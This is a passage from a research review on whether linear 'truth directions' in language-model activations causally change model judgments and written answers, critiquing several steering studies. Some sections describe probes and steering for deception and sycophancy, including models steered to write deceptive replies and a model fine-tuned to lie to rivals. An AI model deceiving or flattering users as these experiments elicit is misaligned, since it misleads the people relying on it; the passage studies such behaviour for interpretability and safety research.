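The reading results give some reason to expect that moving the activations would change the model's answers only slightly. When the prompt called the premises incorrect instead of correct, the model's average probability fell only from 0.61 to 0.58 for entailed hypotheses and rose from 0.37 to 0.42 for contradicted ones, while the difference-in-means probe's scores moved by 28 and 25 points. If moving the activations also had about a third of the effect of changing the word on the model's answers, they would shift by one or two points. This is only a guess, because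 Schouten and colleagues did not report the model's output after the intervention.

It is also unclear whether the direction tracks the model's own judgment of a premise or what the text asserts about it. At the most accurate layers of the 13B probes fitted with premises, changing "correct" to "incorrect" moved the scores 1.00 to 1.35 times as much as adding the affirmed premise had. The change would have made little difference if the probes tracked the model's own judgment, since December falls in New York's winter however the prompt labels that premise. So the direction seems to track, at least in part, what the text asserts, and moving a premise along it may be closer to changing what the model has been told than to changing what it has learned.

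The experiment is also weak evidence about whether a direction changes the model's judgments across domains, because the directions came from EntailmentBank hypotheses and the premises came from the same dataset. A follow-up could use SNLI, a dataset of picture descriptions on which Schouten and colleagues tested their probes but didn't intervene. One of its premises describes four children playing in water, and the hypothesis is that the children are wet. The model can't see the picture, so it has much less prior knowledge to rely on. Applying an EntailmentBank direction to SNLI premises and recording the model's answers would test whether changing how true a premise looks changes what the model infers, and whether that effect transfers to another domain.

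In a related test on pretrained models, Ravfogel and colleagues found that the correct ending of a factual sentence was less probable after false sentences than after true ones. This need not involve inference, since the model may only be detecting that the text is unreliable. Their intervention adds a multiple of μ⁺ − μ⁻ to every position in a layer, including the final sentence, so it can't isolate the earlier sentences' effect on the final one.

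### Does the direction itself change with context?

An added passage can change the truth direction as well as a statement's position along it. Adarsh and colleagues measured this in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. One of their statements is that Lough Foyle, an inlet on the Irish border, is a territory of the United Kingdom, and the added passage explains that the territory is disputed. The prompt tells the model to answer either Yes or No and then justify it. Each statement yields four prompts, one for each answer with and without the passage, and the dataset's label determines which answer is true.

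The truth vector for a statement is the activation at the end of the prompt with the true answer minus that at the end of the prompt with the false one. Call it v_c with the passage and v_n without. Adarsh and colleagues compare the two by angle and by length, then average over statements:

angle = arccos( v_c·v_n / (‖v_c‖ ‖v_n‖) )

relative length = ‖v_c‖ / ‖v_n‖

In early layers the two vectors were almost at right angles. The angle was smallest near layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, and between layers 20 and 25 in Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, but never reached zero. When the passage contradicted what a model had learned in training, the angle grew again in the later layers of every model except SmolLM3. Relative lengths in the last layer ranged from 0.85 to 1.34, and were above 1 for all eight datasets in Llama.

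For any one statement, the true answer is always the same word, so these vectors include not only truth but also the difference between being told to write Yes and being told to write No. Averaging the vectors over many statements could cancel that difference, but Adarsh and colleagues calculate the angle before averaging. The angles also correlated only weakly with changes in the models' output probabilities, so they can't replace a steering experiment.

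In July 2026, Adarsh and colleagues published a later version of the study that adds steering with difference-in-means directions. The table shows how often steering switched the answer's label between true and false, averaged over the eight datasets, with the lowest and highest rates in brackets.

| Model | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% (100 in all) | 100% (100 in all) |
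| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 99.7% (98.2 to 100) | 100% (100 in all) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4% (71.4 to 100) | 100% (100 in all) |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.2% (44.6 to 100) | 57.3% (11.4 to 100) |

Qwen did worse with a passage than without one on seven of the eight datasets. When the passage contradicted the model's knowledge, the rate fell from 57 to 11 per cent. Qwen's best steering strength was 50 in 14 of the 16 cases, and no model's best strength was higher, so the search may have stopped before reaching a strength that would work.

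The near-perfect rates are less impressive than they look, because Adarsh and colleagues report results for the layer and strength that switched the most labels in each case and did not compare against a random vector. They also used only statements for which the model wrote the requested answer in all four prompts. If the steering prompts also told the model which answer to give, a switch shows that the model stopped following the instruction, which it could do without changing its judgment about Lough Foyle.

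Causal generality depends mostly on whether the same vector worked in both conditions. Adarsh and colleagues don't specify this, but they probably fitted a new vector for each condition. They chose the layer separately, and for several datasets the best layer differed between the two conditions, which normally means a different vector. If so, the table shows that each context has a direction that works within it, but not that a direction fitted without a passage still works when the passage is added.

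*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) compares the effects of the same steering directions in an empty prompt and after a conversation. In the empty prompt, steering made the model answer more as if every question were factual. It had a similar effect after a conversation about consciousness, but the opposite effect after one about chakras.

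## Does a direction that shifts truth judgments also change the answers the model writes?

Marks and Tegmark's models chose between TRUE and FALSE for statements written by others. To make a model more truthful, a direction has to change the statements the model writes itself. A direction can change either the model's judgments or its own writing with little effect on the other. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) made a model's written answers more truthful while hardly changing how it ranked answers written by others. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) found directions that clearly changed a model's verdicts on a conversation but left its own replies almost unchanged.

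### Judging a text and writing one

In a judging test, the model gives a one-word verdict on a fixed text, but in a writing test it produces dozens of tokens, each of which becomes part of the input for the next. Researchers usually add the vector at every new token, so its effect can build up until the text becomes incoherent. Adding a small vector may also have no visible effect, because a model that always picks the most probable next token will write the same answer until the vector makes a different token the most probable.

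It is also less clear what a truth direction should do to an unfinished answer. Suppose a model has started to write that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Raising the truth score of its activations might lead it to write a true sentence instead, or to treat "Sydney" as correct and continue. Getting the model to judge a false statement true counts as success in a judging test but as failure in a writing test.

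### Choosing attention heads by how well they read

In LLaMA-7B, probes classified TruthfulQA answers about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model answered the questions. Li and colleagues tried to close this gap by changing the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention mechanism. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers.

For every head, they fitted a logistic-regression probe on its output at the last token of a question and answer. Many heads classified at chance level, while the best reached 83.3 per cent on held-out pairs. They ranked the heads by this accuracy and intervened on the top 48. At each token the model wrote, they replaced a chosen head's output x with

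x + ασθ

where θ is the head's truth direction with length 1, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, and α is the strength. The same α therefore gives a larger push to a head whose outputs vary more.

Li and colleagues used probe accuracy to choose where to intervene, and tried several directions at those places, each at the strength that worked best for it. The main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so the model can't score well by replying "I have no comment". The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the intervention changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text and is 0 when nothing changes.

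| Direction | α | True and informative (%) | True (%) | True answer ranked first (%) | Change on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 32.3 | 25.8 | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 5 | 33.4 | 34.7 | 26.2 | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8 | 36.3 | 27.0 | 0.06 |
| Difference-in-means | 20 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 28.8 | 0.27 |

The difference in means improved the main score by 11.8 points, while the probe weights improved it by 4.3. Marks and Tegmark later found the same advantage for verdicts. But the difference in means also disturbed the model's other predictions more than four times as much as the probe weights did, so it may lead partly because it can be applied more strongly. The random direction is a weak control because it barely disturbed the model at the same α. A random vector strong enough to raise the disturbance to 0.27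 would have been a fairer comparison.

Probe accuracy was a useful guide to which heads to intervene on, even though the probes' own directions were not the best ones to add. When Li and colleagues intervened on every head instead, their best score was lower, at 35.4.

The ranking column is closer to a test of judgment, because the model assigns probabilities to answers that people wrote. Ranking accuracy rose by only 3.1 points, while the share of the model's own answers that were true rose by 13.5. The contrast was sharper when Li and colleagues used just 5 per cent of the questions to find the directions, with the main score rising from 30.5 to 43.5 and ranking accuracy from 25.7 to 25.9. A model can evidently write better answers with little change in which listed answer it gives the highest probability, perhaps because its own wording need not match any of them.

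Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models scored the written answers. People who checked a sample found that the scores slightly overstated truthfulness. The gains were larger on Vicuna, a chat model built from LLaMA, where the share of true answers rose from 55.6 to 88.6 per cent. The main score rose less, from 51.5 to 74.0, so some of the gain in true answers came from the model saying less.

### What carried over to other questions

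Li and colleagues then applied the TruthfulQA directions to three other datasets without changing the heads or the strength. These results go in the off-diagonal cells of the second table.

| Dataset | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (queries to Google) | 46.6 | 51.3 |
| TriviaQA | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 35.7 | 40.2 |

All three scores improved, which is some evidence that the direction's causal effect generalizes across domains, but the scores again measure ranking. For the first two datasets, the model had to give the true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one written by GPT-4. On Natural Questions, its accuracy rose from slightly below chance to slightly above. Li and colleagues suspect that the MMLU score rose because MMLU's format resembles TruthfulQA's. They did not test a random direction on these datasets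 for comparison, and they did not score what the model would have written. The study therefore has strong results for writing within one domain and modest results for ranking across domains, but no results for writing across domains.

### One set of directions, two outcomes

Bajwa and Poesio measured reading, judging and writing in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their main case is deception. They took 306 true facts, cut off the last five words of each, and presented the rest as a reply from an assistant that the prompt described as either honest or deceptive. The reply was identical in both versions, so the model's activations on its words could differ only because of the description.

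They fitted three directions to the activations over the reply: a difference-in-means direction, a logistic-regression direction, and an attention-weighted logistic-regression direction that learns which tokens to weight most. All three point towards deception, so successful steering along them makes the model detect more deception in a text or write more deceptive text. A steering strength of +1 moves the average honest activation to the average deceptive one.

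They tested the directions on two sets of conversations:

- AI Liar has 27 scenarios. In one, a salesperson assures a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt contains no cotton. The reply is the same in the honest and deceptive versions, and only the background facts in the prompt differ.
- Roleplaying has 371 scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie, such as a student who has missed a deadline. The prompt is the same in both versions, but one reply admits to procrastinating and the other invents a sick grandmother.

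In the judging test, the prompt contained two solved examples, then an honest conversation, then a question asking whether the assistant was being deceptive. Bajwa and Poesio steered only the conversation and computed the NIE from the probabilities of YES and NO. In the writing test, they deleted the assistant's last reply and had the model write a new one, steering every token of the prompt and the reply. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 24 replies per setting for deception and for coherence, each from 1 to 10.

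| Test set | Direction | AUROC | NIE at +1 | NIE at +2 | Rated deception, unsteered → +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Liar | Difference-in-means | 0.992 | 0.00 | +0.05 | 2.1 → 2.9 |
| AI Liar | Logistic regression | 0.974 | −0.05 | −0.09 | 2.1 → 3.5 |
| AI Liar | Attention-weighted | 0.989 | 0.00 | +0.01 | 2.1 → 3.1 |
| Roleplaying | Difference-in-means | 0.654 | +0.13 | +0.35 | 6.7 → 6.7 |
| Roleplaying | Logistic regression | 0.706 | −0.02 | +0.04 | 6.7 → 7.0 |
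| Roleplaying | Attention-weighted | 0.657 | +0.09 | +0.21 | 6.7 → 7.1 |

On AI Liar, the directions classified almost perfectly but hardly moved the model's verdict. The difference-in-means direction reached an NIE of 0.046, and the logistic regression direction pushed the verdict the wrong way. On Roleplaying, no probe scored above 0.706, yet the difference-in-means direction moved the verdict by 0.349 of the normal gap. Even within Roleplaying, the best classifier, logistic regression, had the smallest effect.

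The replies changed little on either set, and with only 24 replies per setting, small changes could be noise. If ratings vary by about three points from one reply to the next, the average of 24 has a standard error of about 0.6. Logistic regression produced the largest rise on AI Liar, although it had moved the verdict the opposite way.

Roleplaying also leaves less room for an increase in deception, because its prompts give the model a reason to lie and the unsteered replies already averaged 6.7 for deception. Subtracting the direction would therefore be a more useful test on these prompts than adding it. At a strength of −2, the difference-in-means direction raised rated deception to 8.0 and cut coherence from 6.3 to 3.0, so subtracting it seems to have damaged the replies without making them more honest.

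### Could small gaps distort the NIEs?

The NIE divides the shift by the model's normal gap between deceptive and honest conversations, so a trivial shift looks large when that gap is small. Bajwa and Poesio don't report the gaps. Suppose the gap in P(YES) − P(NO) were 0.70 on AI Liar and 0.10 on Roleplaying. The NIEs of 0.046 and 0.349 would then both correspond to shifts of about 0.03, and the contrast between the two sets would disappear.

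Some normal gaps in the study are small. Bajwa and Poesio also tested directions for high-stakes situations. One of these directions produced NIEs from −4.30 to +1.57 on text like the training data. P(YES) − P(NO) can only range from −1 to 1, so the normal gap on that text is at most 2 / (4.30 + 1.57), or 0.34. The NIEs on AI Liar and Roleplaying are too small for this calculation to give a useful limit.

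The set-up suggests that the gap is more likely to be small on AI Liar, where the model has to compare identical replies with different background facts, than on Roleplaying, where the honest student confesses. If so, correcting for the gap would make the contrast between the sets larger. Comparisons between directions on the same set are valid whatever the size of the gap, because they share a denominator.

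### Deception is not falsehood

The training pairs contain only true facts, so these directions represent something about the speaker rather than the difference between a true statement and a false one. A model could judge it true that Pluto was reclassified in 2006 and still judge that a speaker who says so is trying to mislead. In AI Liar, as in the training data, the replies match and the prompt differs, which may be why the probes classify it so well. The results are good evidence that a direction can classify text, shift the model's judgments or change its written answers without doing all three. They are weaker evidence about directions fitted on true and false statements.

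Sycophancy is closer to factual truth, because agreeing with a claim counts as sycophantic only when the claim is false. In each example, a professor states a belief, such as that Bishkek is in Germany, and the assistant either agrees or gives the right answer. Bajwa and Poesio trained on claims about cities, translations, companies and other topics, then tested on arithmetic. The table compares all three behaviours on new data.

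| Behaviour | Reading layer | Steering layers | Best reader (AUROC) | Largest NIE at +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 | Logistic regression (0.722, both sets pooled) | Difference-in-means (0.35, Roleplaying) |
| High stakes | 20 | 6–10 | Logistic regression (0.774) | Difference-in-means (1.34) |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 | Difference-in-means, last token only (0.879) | Attention-weighted (0.77) |

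Bajwa and Poesio chose the reading layer by AUROC and the steering layers by NIE, and they fitted a new direction at each steering layer. For high stakes and sycophancy, they therefore did not steer with the vectors that produced the AUROCs. Deception comes closest to a test of the same vector for both reading and steering, because its reading layer, layer 12, is among the steering layers. They also used difference-in-means directions to choose the layers, which slightly favours that method.

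For sycophancy the usual order reverses, possibly because of the data. The replies follow a template and differ mainly in the last content word. Averaging over all tokens dilutes that difference, while the attention-weighted probe learns to focus on the answer. The difference-in-means direction from the last token classified best, but Bajwa and Poesio never steered with it. The reversal could therefore be due more to which tokens they averaged than to which method they used.

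In the high-stakes results, the effect on judgments carried over to a new domain much better than the effect on writing. On text like the training data, adding the difference in means at +2 raised the rated urgency of the model's replies from 4.1 to 7.5. On real conversations from another dataset, it moved the verdict by more than the full normal gap but raised the urgency rating only from 1.7 to 2.4.

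### When the text breaks down

In one sycophancy setting, the model's judgments and its own replies moved in opposite directions. At strength +1 on arithmetic, the difference-in-means direction made the model less likely to call a conversation sycophantic, with an NIE of −0.92, but its replies rose from 1.0 to 9.4 on the sycophancy scale. Coherence fell from 8.2 to 4.2. At +2, coherence dropped to 1, the minimum, and the sycophancy rating returned to 1. Because the increase in sycophancy at +1 disappeared at +2, it could be a real change in behaviour or a side effect of damaged text that happens to repeat the user's claim.

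Zolfaghari (2026) encountered the same problem in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on incorrect answers, and found a direction for each model that separated the two versions' activations almost perfectly. Four of the five directions transferred from TruthfulQA to MMLU with AUROCs above 0.99. Zolfaghari then added each direction to the activations of the version trained on correct answers, at up to twice the typical length of an activation.

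Steering Llama-3.1-8B at +1 raised the share of wrong answers from 53 to 80 per cent, but steering at −1 also raised it, to 78 per cent. Most of the steered examples that Zolfaghari inspected were repeated strings. The scoring method compared each output with a correct and an incorrect reference answer, so it classified even gibberish as right or wrong. Zolfaghari draws no causal conclusion. The near-perfect AUROCs also fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 when the questions were reworded.

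### Two results on correctness that seem to conflict

Two studies from 2026 steered small models along a direction for whether an answer is correct, and reached opposite conclusions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fitted the direction on 200 TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 617. Qwen2-7B's error rate was 56 per cent without steering, 61 per cent at the strongest push towards "incorrect", and 52 per cent at the strongest push towards "correct". The headline effect of 9.1 points is the difference between the two extremes. Compared with no steering, the push towards "correct" reduced the error rate by about four points. Cho and colleagues repeated the test on five more models, with a random direction and one at right angles to the learned direction as controls.

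| Model | Learned direction (points) | Random | Right-angled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | +9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | +9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +10.0 | +2.1 | +3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.4 | +1.6 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The first three rows are convincing. The others are less convincing because, with 617 questions, the difference between two error rates has a standard error of nearly three percentage points if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. In Gemma-2-2B, both controls changed the error rate more than the learned direction did, but with the opposite sign.

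In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found no comparable effect in Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei pushed the model's activations along a correctness direction just before it began to answer, using 30 questions it had previously answered correctly and 30 it had answered wrongly. The strongest pushes towards and away from "correct" each turned 17 per cent of the wrong answers into right ones. Both also made the correct answers slightly less reliable. Most of the changes came from the same five questions, where the model had already been close to giving the right answer.

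The same kind of push along a refusal direction can change what the model writes. It made 97 per cent of wrong answers open with words such as "As of", which is how the model usually starts a refusal, though only 30 per cent became refusals. Pushing the opposite way turned most refusals into wrong answers. Unlike a refusal, which needs only a standard opening, a correct answer needs a particular fact.

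| | Cho and colleagues | Kazei |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2-7B and five others | Qwen3-1.7B |
| Layer | 20 of 28 in Qwen2-7B | 18 of 28 |
| Source of the direction | Finished answers, true or false | The prompt, before any answer |
| Timing of the push | Every token | Once, at the last prompt token |
| Greatest strength | A quarter of the typical activation length | 3,000, against a typical length of 1,640 at the last layer |
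| Questions | Common misconceptions | Well-known, obscure and very recent facts |
| Scoring | Overlap with words in the reference answers | A model labels each answer correct, wrong or a refusal |
| Test size | 617 questions | 60 questions |

Layer depth and model size are unlikely explanations. The layers are at similar depths, and Cho and colleagues found the full 9.1-point effect in Qwen2-1.5B, which is slightly smaller than Kazei's model. The difference between Qwen2 and Qwen3 could still matter.

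The studies differ more in the directions they used. Cho and colleagues contrasted true and false answers to the same question. Kazei's direction predicts whether the model will answer a question correctly. Its accuracy was 82.4 per cent, only 2.4 points higher than that of a classifier that used features of the question and its expected difficulty. Kazei's direction may mostly represent how easy the question looks. If so, steering with it could make a hard question look easy to the model but wouldn't supply the answer. TruthfulQA suits steering better, because a model can often produce either the misconception or the truth. Kazei also names the choice of questions and the kind of contrast as possible reasons for the conflict with Li and colleagues' results.

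The timing of the push could also matter. The effect of a single push before the answer must last until the model reaches the decisive word, while a push at every token acts on that word directly. Kazei's strongest pushes were much larger, probably well beyond the length of the activation, and pushes that large can change answers just by disrupting the computation. That would fit the equal effects of pushing in either direction.

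Sample size alone may explain much of the conflict. Cho and colleagues removed about one in fourteen of Qwen2-7B's errors by pushing the model towards "correct". At that rate, Kazei's 30 wrong answers would yield a net gain of about two correct answers, which is easy to miss when five answers change whichever way the model is pushed.

The scoring also leaves doubts about the positive result. Many of TruthfulQA's correct answers deny the question's premise, so a vector that made the model more likely to write "no" or "nothing" could raise word overlap with those answers. In a separate check on 300 written answers, Cho and colleagues found that word overlap and a model's ratings agreed poorly. Multiple-choice answers avoid this problem because the chosen letter is right or wrong. On such questions, they found that classification was also worse on the model's own answers, with an AUROC of 0.688,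 compared with 0.957 on answers supplied to it.

Neither study tests whether steering with a correctness direction changes written answers in a new domain. There is little reason to expect this from Cho and colleagues' probes trained on TruthfulQA alone, which averaged AUROCs of only 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the instruction-tuned models. Steering with one of these multi-dataset directions on multiple-choice questions from a dataset left out of training would test transfer without relying on word overlap.

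## Is the direction that reads truth in the most domains the best one to steer with?

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (February 2026), Ying, Ravfogel, Kriegeskorte and Hase steered with the kind of multi-dataset direction that Cho and colleagues used only for classification. They fitted one direction on many kinds of truth together and others on one kind each, then used each one to steer a model on factual questions from outside the training data. Most of the specialised directions steered better than the general one.

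### What counts as honest

The experiments start from statements of five types:

| Truth type | True or honest | False or dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides and three angles | It has four of each |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs |
| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a equals c | In that case, a never equals c |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
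| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong | It is wrong |

The team used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to generate about 1,200 statements for each of the first four types, then filtered them by hand. The 4,000 ethical examples come from an existing dataset. Some false statements add a "not", while others change a number or substitute a wrong detail, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting negation.

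Two more sets test whether a probe detects truth or something that usually accompanies it. In the set on sycophantic lying, the model first answers a multiple-choice science question. The team then repeats the question with a short biography of an expert user who prefers a particular answer. If the model switches to the user's answer, the reply counts as a lie. Each lie is paired with an honest reply to the same question and biography, except that the user prefers the model's first answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement alone can't distinguish them. The label records whether the model changed its answer, not whether the answer is false, but the results were much the same when the team kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly.

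In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects a false statement, so a true one counts as a lie.

### One probe per domain, and one for all of them

The team fitted logistic-regression probes at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B, using activations averaged over the reply. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 in its own domain. The probes for the five truth types transferred well to one another, but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five truth types, well below chance.

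A single probe trained on all the domains together did about as well in each domain as the best specialised probe. One direction can therefore cover two domains even when probes transfer poorly between them. The truthfulness spectrum hypothesis explains this by supposing that general and specialised directions coexist in the same activation space. A probe trained on one domain can learn any mixture of the two kinds, because its training data don't distinguish between them.

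*The Truth Was Never Gone* demonstrates this kind of ambiguity with a game in which a model should report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally exchanges could be tracking either. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that learned to deceive rivals, such a probe scored 0.006 on rival exchanges, as a probe that tracked the required answer would. A probe trained on both kinds of exchange, always labeled with the true bit, scored 1.000.

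Training a probe on mixed contexts recovers truth only if truth is the label in every context, which isn't the case in the expectation-inverted set. The joint probe has to score a true statement as honest after an ordinary prompt but as a lie after the dishonest prompt. No weighted sum of "the statement is true" and "the prompt asks for dishonesty" can do this, because the weight on truth would have to change sign between prompts. The joint probe must therefore use some other feature, perhaps whether the reply fits what the user asked for. A direction that classifies all these sets correctly can't be a direction for literal truth, so there is less reason to expect steering with it to improve factual answers. The team lists sycophantic lying, but not the expectation-inverted set, among the training data for the steering experiment.

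### What the angle between two probes predicts

The team also looked for a geometric measure that predicts which probes transfer. Ordinary cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, explained 56 per cent of the variation in AUROC. A version weighted by the test data, called Mahalanobis cosine similarity, explained 98 per cent:

similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / ( √(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B) )

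Here w_A is the direction trained on one domain, w_B is the direction trained on the test domain, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A high correlation means that the transferred probe scores the statements much as the test domain's own probe does, so we would expect it to classify them well too.

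Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why the relation between AUROC and this similarity is so close to a straight line. If half the statements are true, scores within each class follow a normal distribution, and the two class averages lie s standard deviations apart, then the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the test domain's own probe separates the classes very well, the similarity is close to s/√(4 + s²). As s rises from 1 to 2, the AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.92 and the similarity from 0.45 to 0.71. Both curves flatten as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. Across three models and 24 datasets, the similarity explained at least 93 per cent of the variation in AUROC in every condition they tested except with difference-in-means probes, where it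 explained only 79 per cent.

This measure predicts how well a probe reads truth, but it has no obvious bearing on how well the probe steers. The ordinary cosine similarity was near zero for most pairs of probes, even though a probe for definitional truth scored 0.99 on empirical truth. Two probes can therefore rank statements almost identically while their vectors are nearly at right angles. Activations hardly vary along most of the 8,192 dimensions, so differences between the probes there barely affect the ranking. But steering moves the activations along every component of the vector, including those where they hardly vary.

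### Removing the shared directions first

Training on all domains finds a general direction, but training on one domain doesn't isolate a specialised one, because the probe also uses whatever that domain shares with others. The team's solution is Stratified INLP, a layered form of iterative nullspace projection. It removes the shared directions before looking for the specialised ones:

1. Fit a probe on all domains together and scale its direction v to length 1.
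2. Remove v from every activation, as in ablation.
3. Fit a new probe on the altered activations, remove its direction too, and repeat.
4. Do the same for groups of domains that still share directions, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth.
5. Fit probes on one domain at a time, using only what remains.

Each new direction is at right angles to all those already removed. In the 70B model, the accuracy of the first general direction ranged from 85 per cent on logical statements to 100 per cent on a benchmark about concealing insider trading. The next four also classified well across domains, so the model has several general truth directions. The specialised directions were accurate in their own domains but near chance in most others.

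It is unclear how many shared directions the team removed. The main text lists five for all domains, three for the truth types other than ethical, and six for definitional, empirical and fictional truth, 14 in total. An appendix lists groups of five, three, four and ten, 22 in total, while another caption gives 21. The number matters because removing more shared directions should leave the remaining directions more specialised.

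The team used LEACE to look for directions between the two extremes. LEACE changes activations as little as possible while preventing any linear probe from predicting a chosen label. The team erased one truth type at a time and refitted every probe. Probes for the other types still worked in their own domains, but they now transferred well to some domains and failed completely in others. The erased directions must have carried information that only some domains shared. In a mathematical model fitted to these results, directions shared by three to six domains had the most capacity.

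### Steering on questions outside the training data

For the steering test, the team switched to Llama-3.1-8B. They ran Stratified INLP on the five truth types, sycophantic lying and factual datasets from earlier studies, and report obtaining 14 specialised directions and one general direction. But in the next sentence they write that they ran "10 general directions and 5 domain-specific ones". They may have removed ten general directions, extracted five for each domain, and steered with the first of each, but they do not explain the numbers.

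The test used 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA Verified, a benchmark with checked answers. The team paired each right answer, a⁺, with a distractor, a⁻, taken from another question with the same type of answer. If the right answer was a person's name, for example, so was the distractor. They measured the model's preference for the right answer as

diff = log P(a⁺) − log P(a⁻)

They then added −2d, where d is the truth direction, to the output of layer 15's feed-forward network and recorded how much diff changed. This network processes each position separately, so the addition affected every token.

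| Direction | Average change in diff | Change in the odds | Change in diff for the most confident tenth | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised (average) | +0.05 | 5% up | about +0.10 | 11% up |
| General | −0.07 | 7% down | about −0.11 | 10% down |

A change of c in diff multiplies the odds P(a⁺)/P(a⁻) by eᶜ. If the right answer starts out ten times as probable as the distractor, the average specialised direction raises that ratio to about 10.5, and the general direction lowers it to about 9.3. Changes this small can reverse the model's preference only when the two answers were almost equally probable. The team also says that the interventions adjusted the model's confidence but did not reliably flip its predictions.

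The push was probably not tiny. Sadeghi and Becker found that activations in the same model, at about the same depth, had an average variance of roughly 0.01 per entry within each class. Over 4,096 entries, this puts a typical activation about 6.4 units from its class average. If d has length 1, the push at every token was 2 units long, nearly a third of that distance.

The general direction raised the probability of both the right answer and the distractor, but it raised the distractor's more. The specialised directions that worked increased the model's preference for the right answer mostly by lowering the distractor's probability, and left the right answer's probability roughly unchanged.

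### Does steering reinforce knowledge or just sharpen the probabilities?

The effects were minimal on questions where the model initially favoured the distractor, and largest where it strongly favoured the right answer. The team concludes that specialised directions reinforce knowledge already in the model.

A simpler process could produce the same pattern. Suppose steering with the general direction makes all the model's probabilities slightly more even, shrinking every difference in log-probability by 2 per cent. A diff of 5 would then fall by 0.10, while a diff near 0 would barely change. Making probabilities more even also tends to raise the least probable answers most, and the distractor is usually less probable than the right answer. A specialised direction that made the probabilities slightly less even would do the reverse, lowering the distractor's probability more than the right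 answer's.

Neither process would need to involve truth. This is a particular concern because the distractors are answers to unrelated questions, so a model can reject them as irrelevant without being able to identify the right answer. The team could separate the two accounts by repeating the measurement on pairs of wrong answers, one more probable than the other. If specialised directions also widened the gap within these pairs, they would be affecting the model's confidence in whichever answer it already favoured.

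### Why might the general direction fail?

The team suggests that the general direction mixes information about facts with information about sycophancy, while SimpleQA tests only facts. Two results support this. The specialised sycophancy direction did even more harm than the general one. Also, probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth were worse at classifying sycophantic lying in chat models than in base models, which have had no chat training. They scored 0.74 in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. A direction that classifies both factual truth and sycophantic lying in a chat model would therefore have to combine fairly separate components.

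If this explanation is right, the problem comes from one unusual training domain, the sycophancy data, and not from generality. A general direction fitted without that data should steer factual answers in the intended way. Marks and Tegmark's results give some reason to expect this, since adding negated city statements to the training data strengthened the steering. The team does not report a comparison of directions fitted with and without the sycophancy data.

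Their other explanation is that the general direction is a weighted sum (a superposition) of specialised directions, and that only the specialised ones affect the output. A probe could then read truth from the sum in many domains even though the model never uses the sum itself. This is hard to reconcile with how the team found the directions. Stratified INLP makes every specialised direction perpendicular to the general one, and a vector can't be a weighted sum of vectors that are all perpendicular to it. If the general direction is a superposition, the directions that make it up must be different from the specialised ones the team steered with.

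A superposition also wouldn't explain the harm by itself. The effects of small pushes roughly add up, so a sum of mostly helpful directions should help too. The sum would need a large share of something harmful, such as the sycophancy direction, to come out at −0.07, which leads back to the first explanation.

### Which way does −2 point?

The researchers do not state whether the steering directions point towards truth or towards lying, and how to interpret the result depends on this. They call lying responses in the sycophancy data positive and honest ones negative. If they labelled all the training data this way, d points towards lying, and adding −2d pushes the model towards honesty. In that case, the specialised directions work as intended and the general one has the opposite effect.

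If d instead points towards truth, the steering pushed the model away from truth and should have made it worse at preferring right answers. The general direction did this, so the specialised directions would be the ones with the wrong effect. The team's interpretation fits only the first reading, which is therefore probably correct. Results at +2 would still be valuable, because a direction that drives the model's preference should have roughly the opposite effect when the sign changes, whereas a push that merely disrupts the model could worsen its preferences with either sign.

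### What did the experiment leave uncontrolled?

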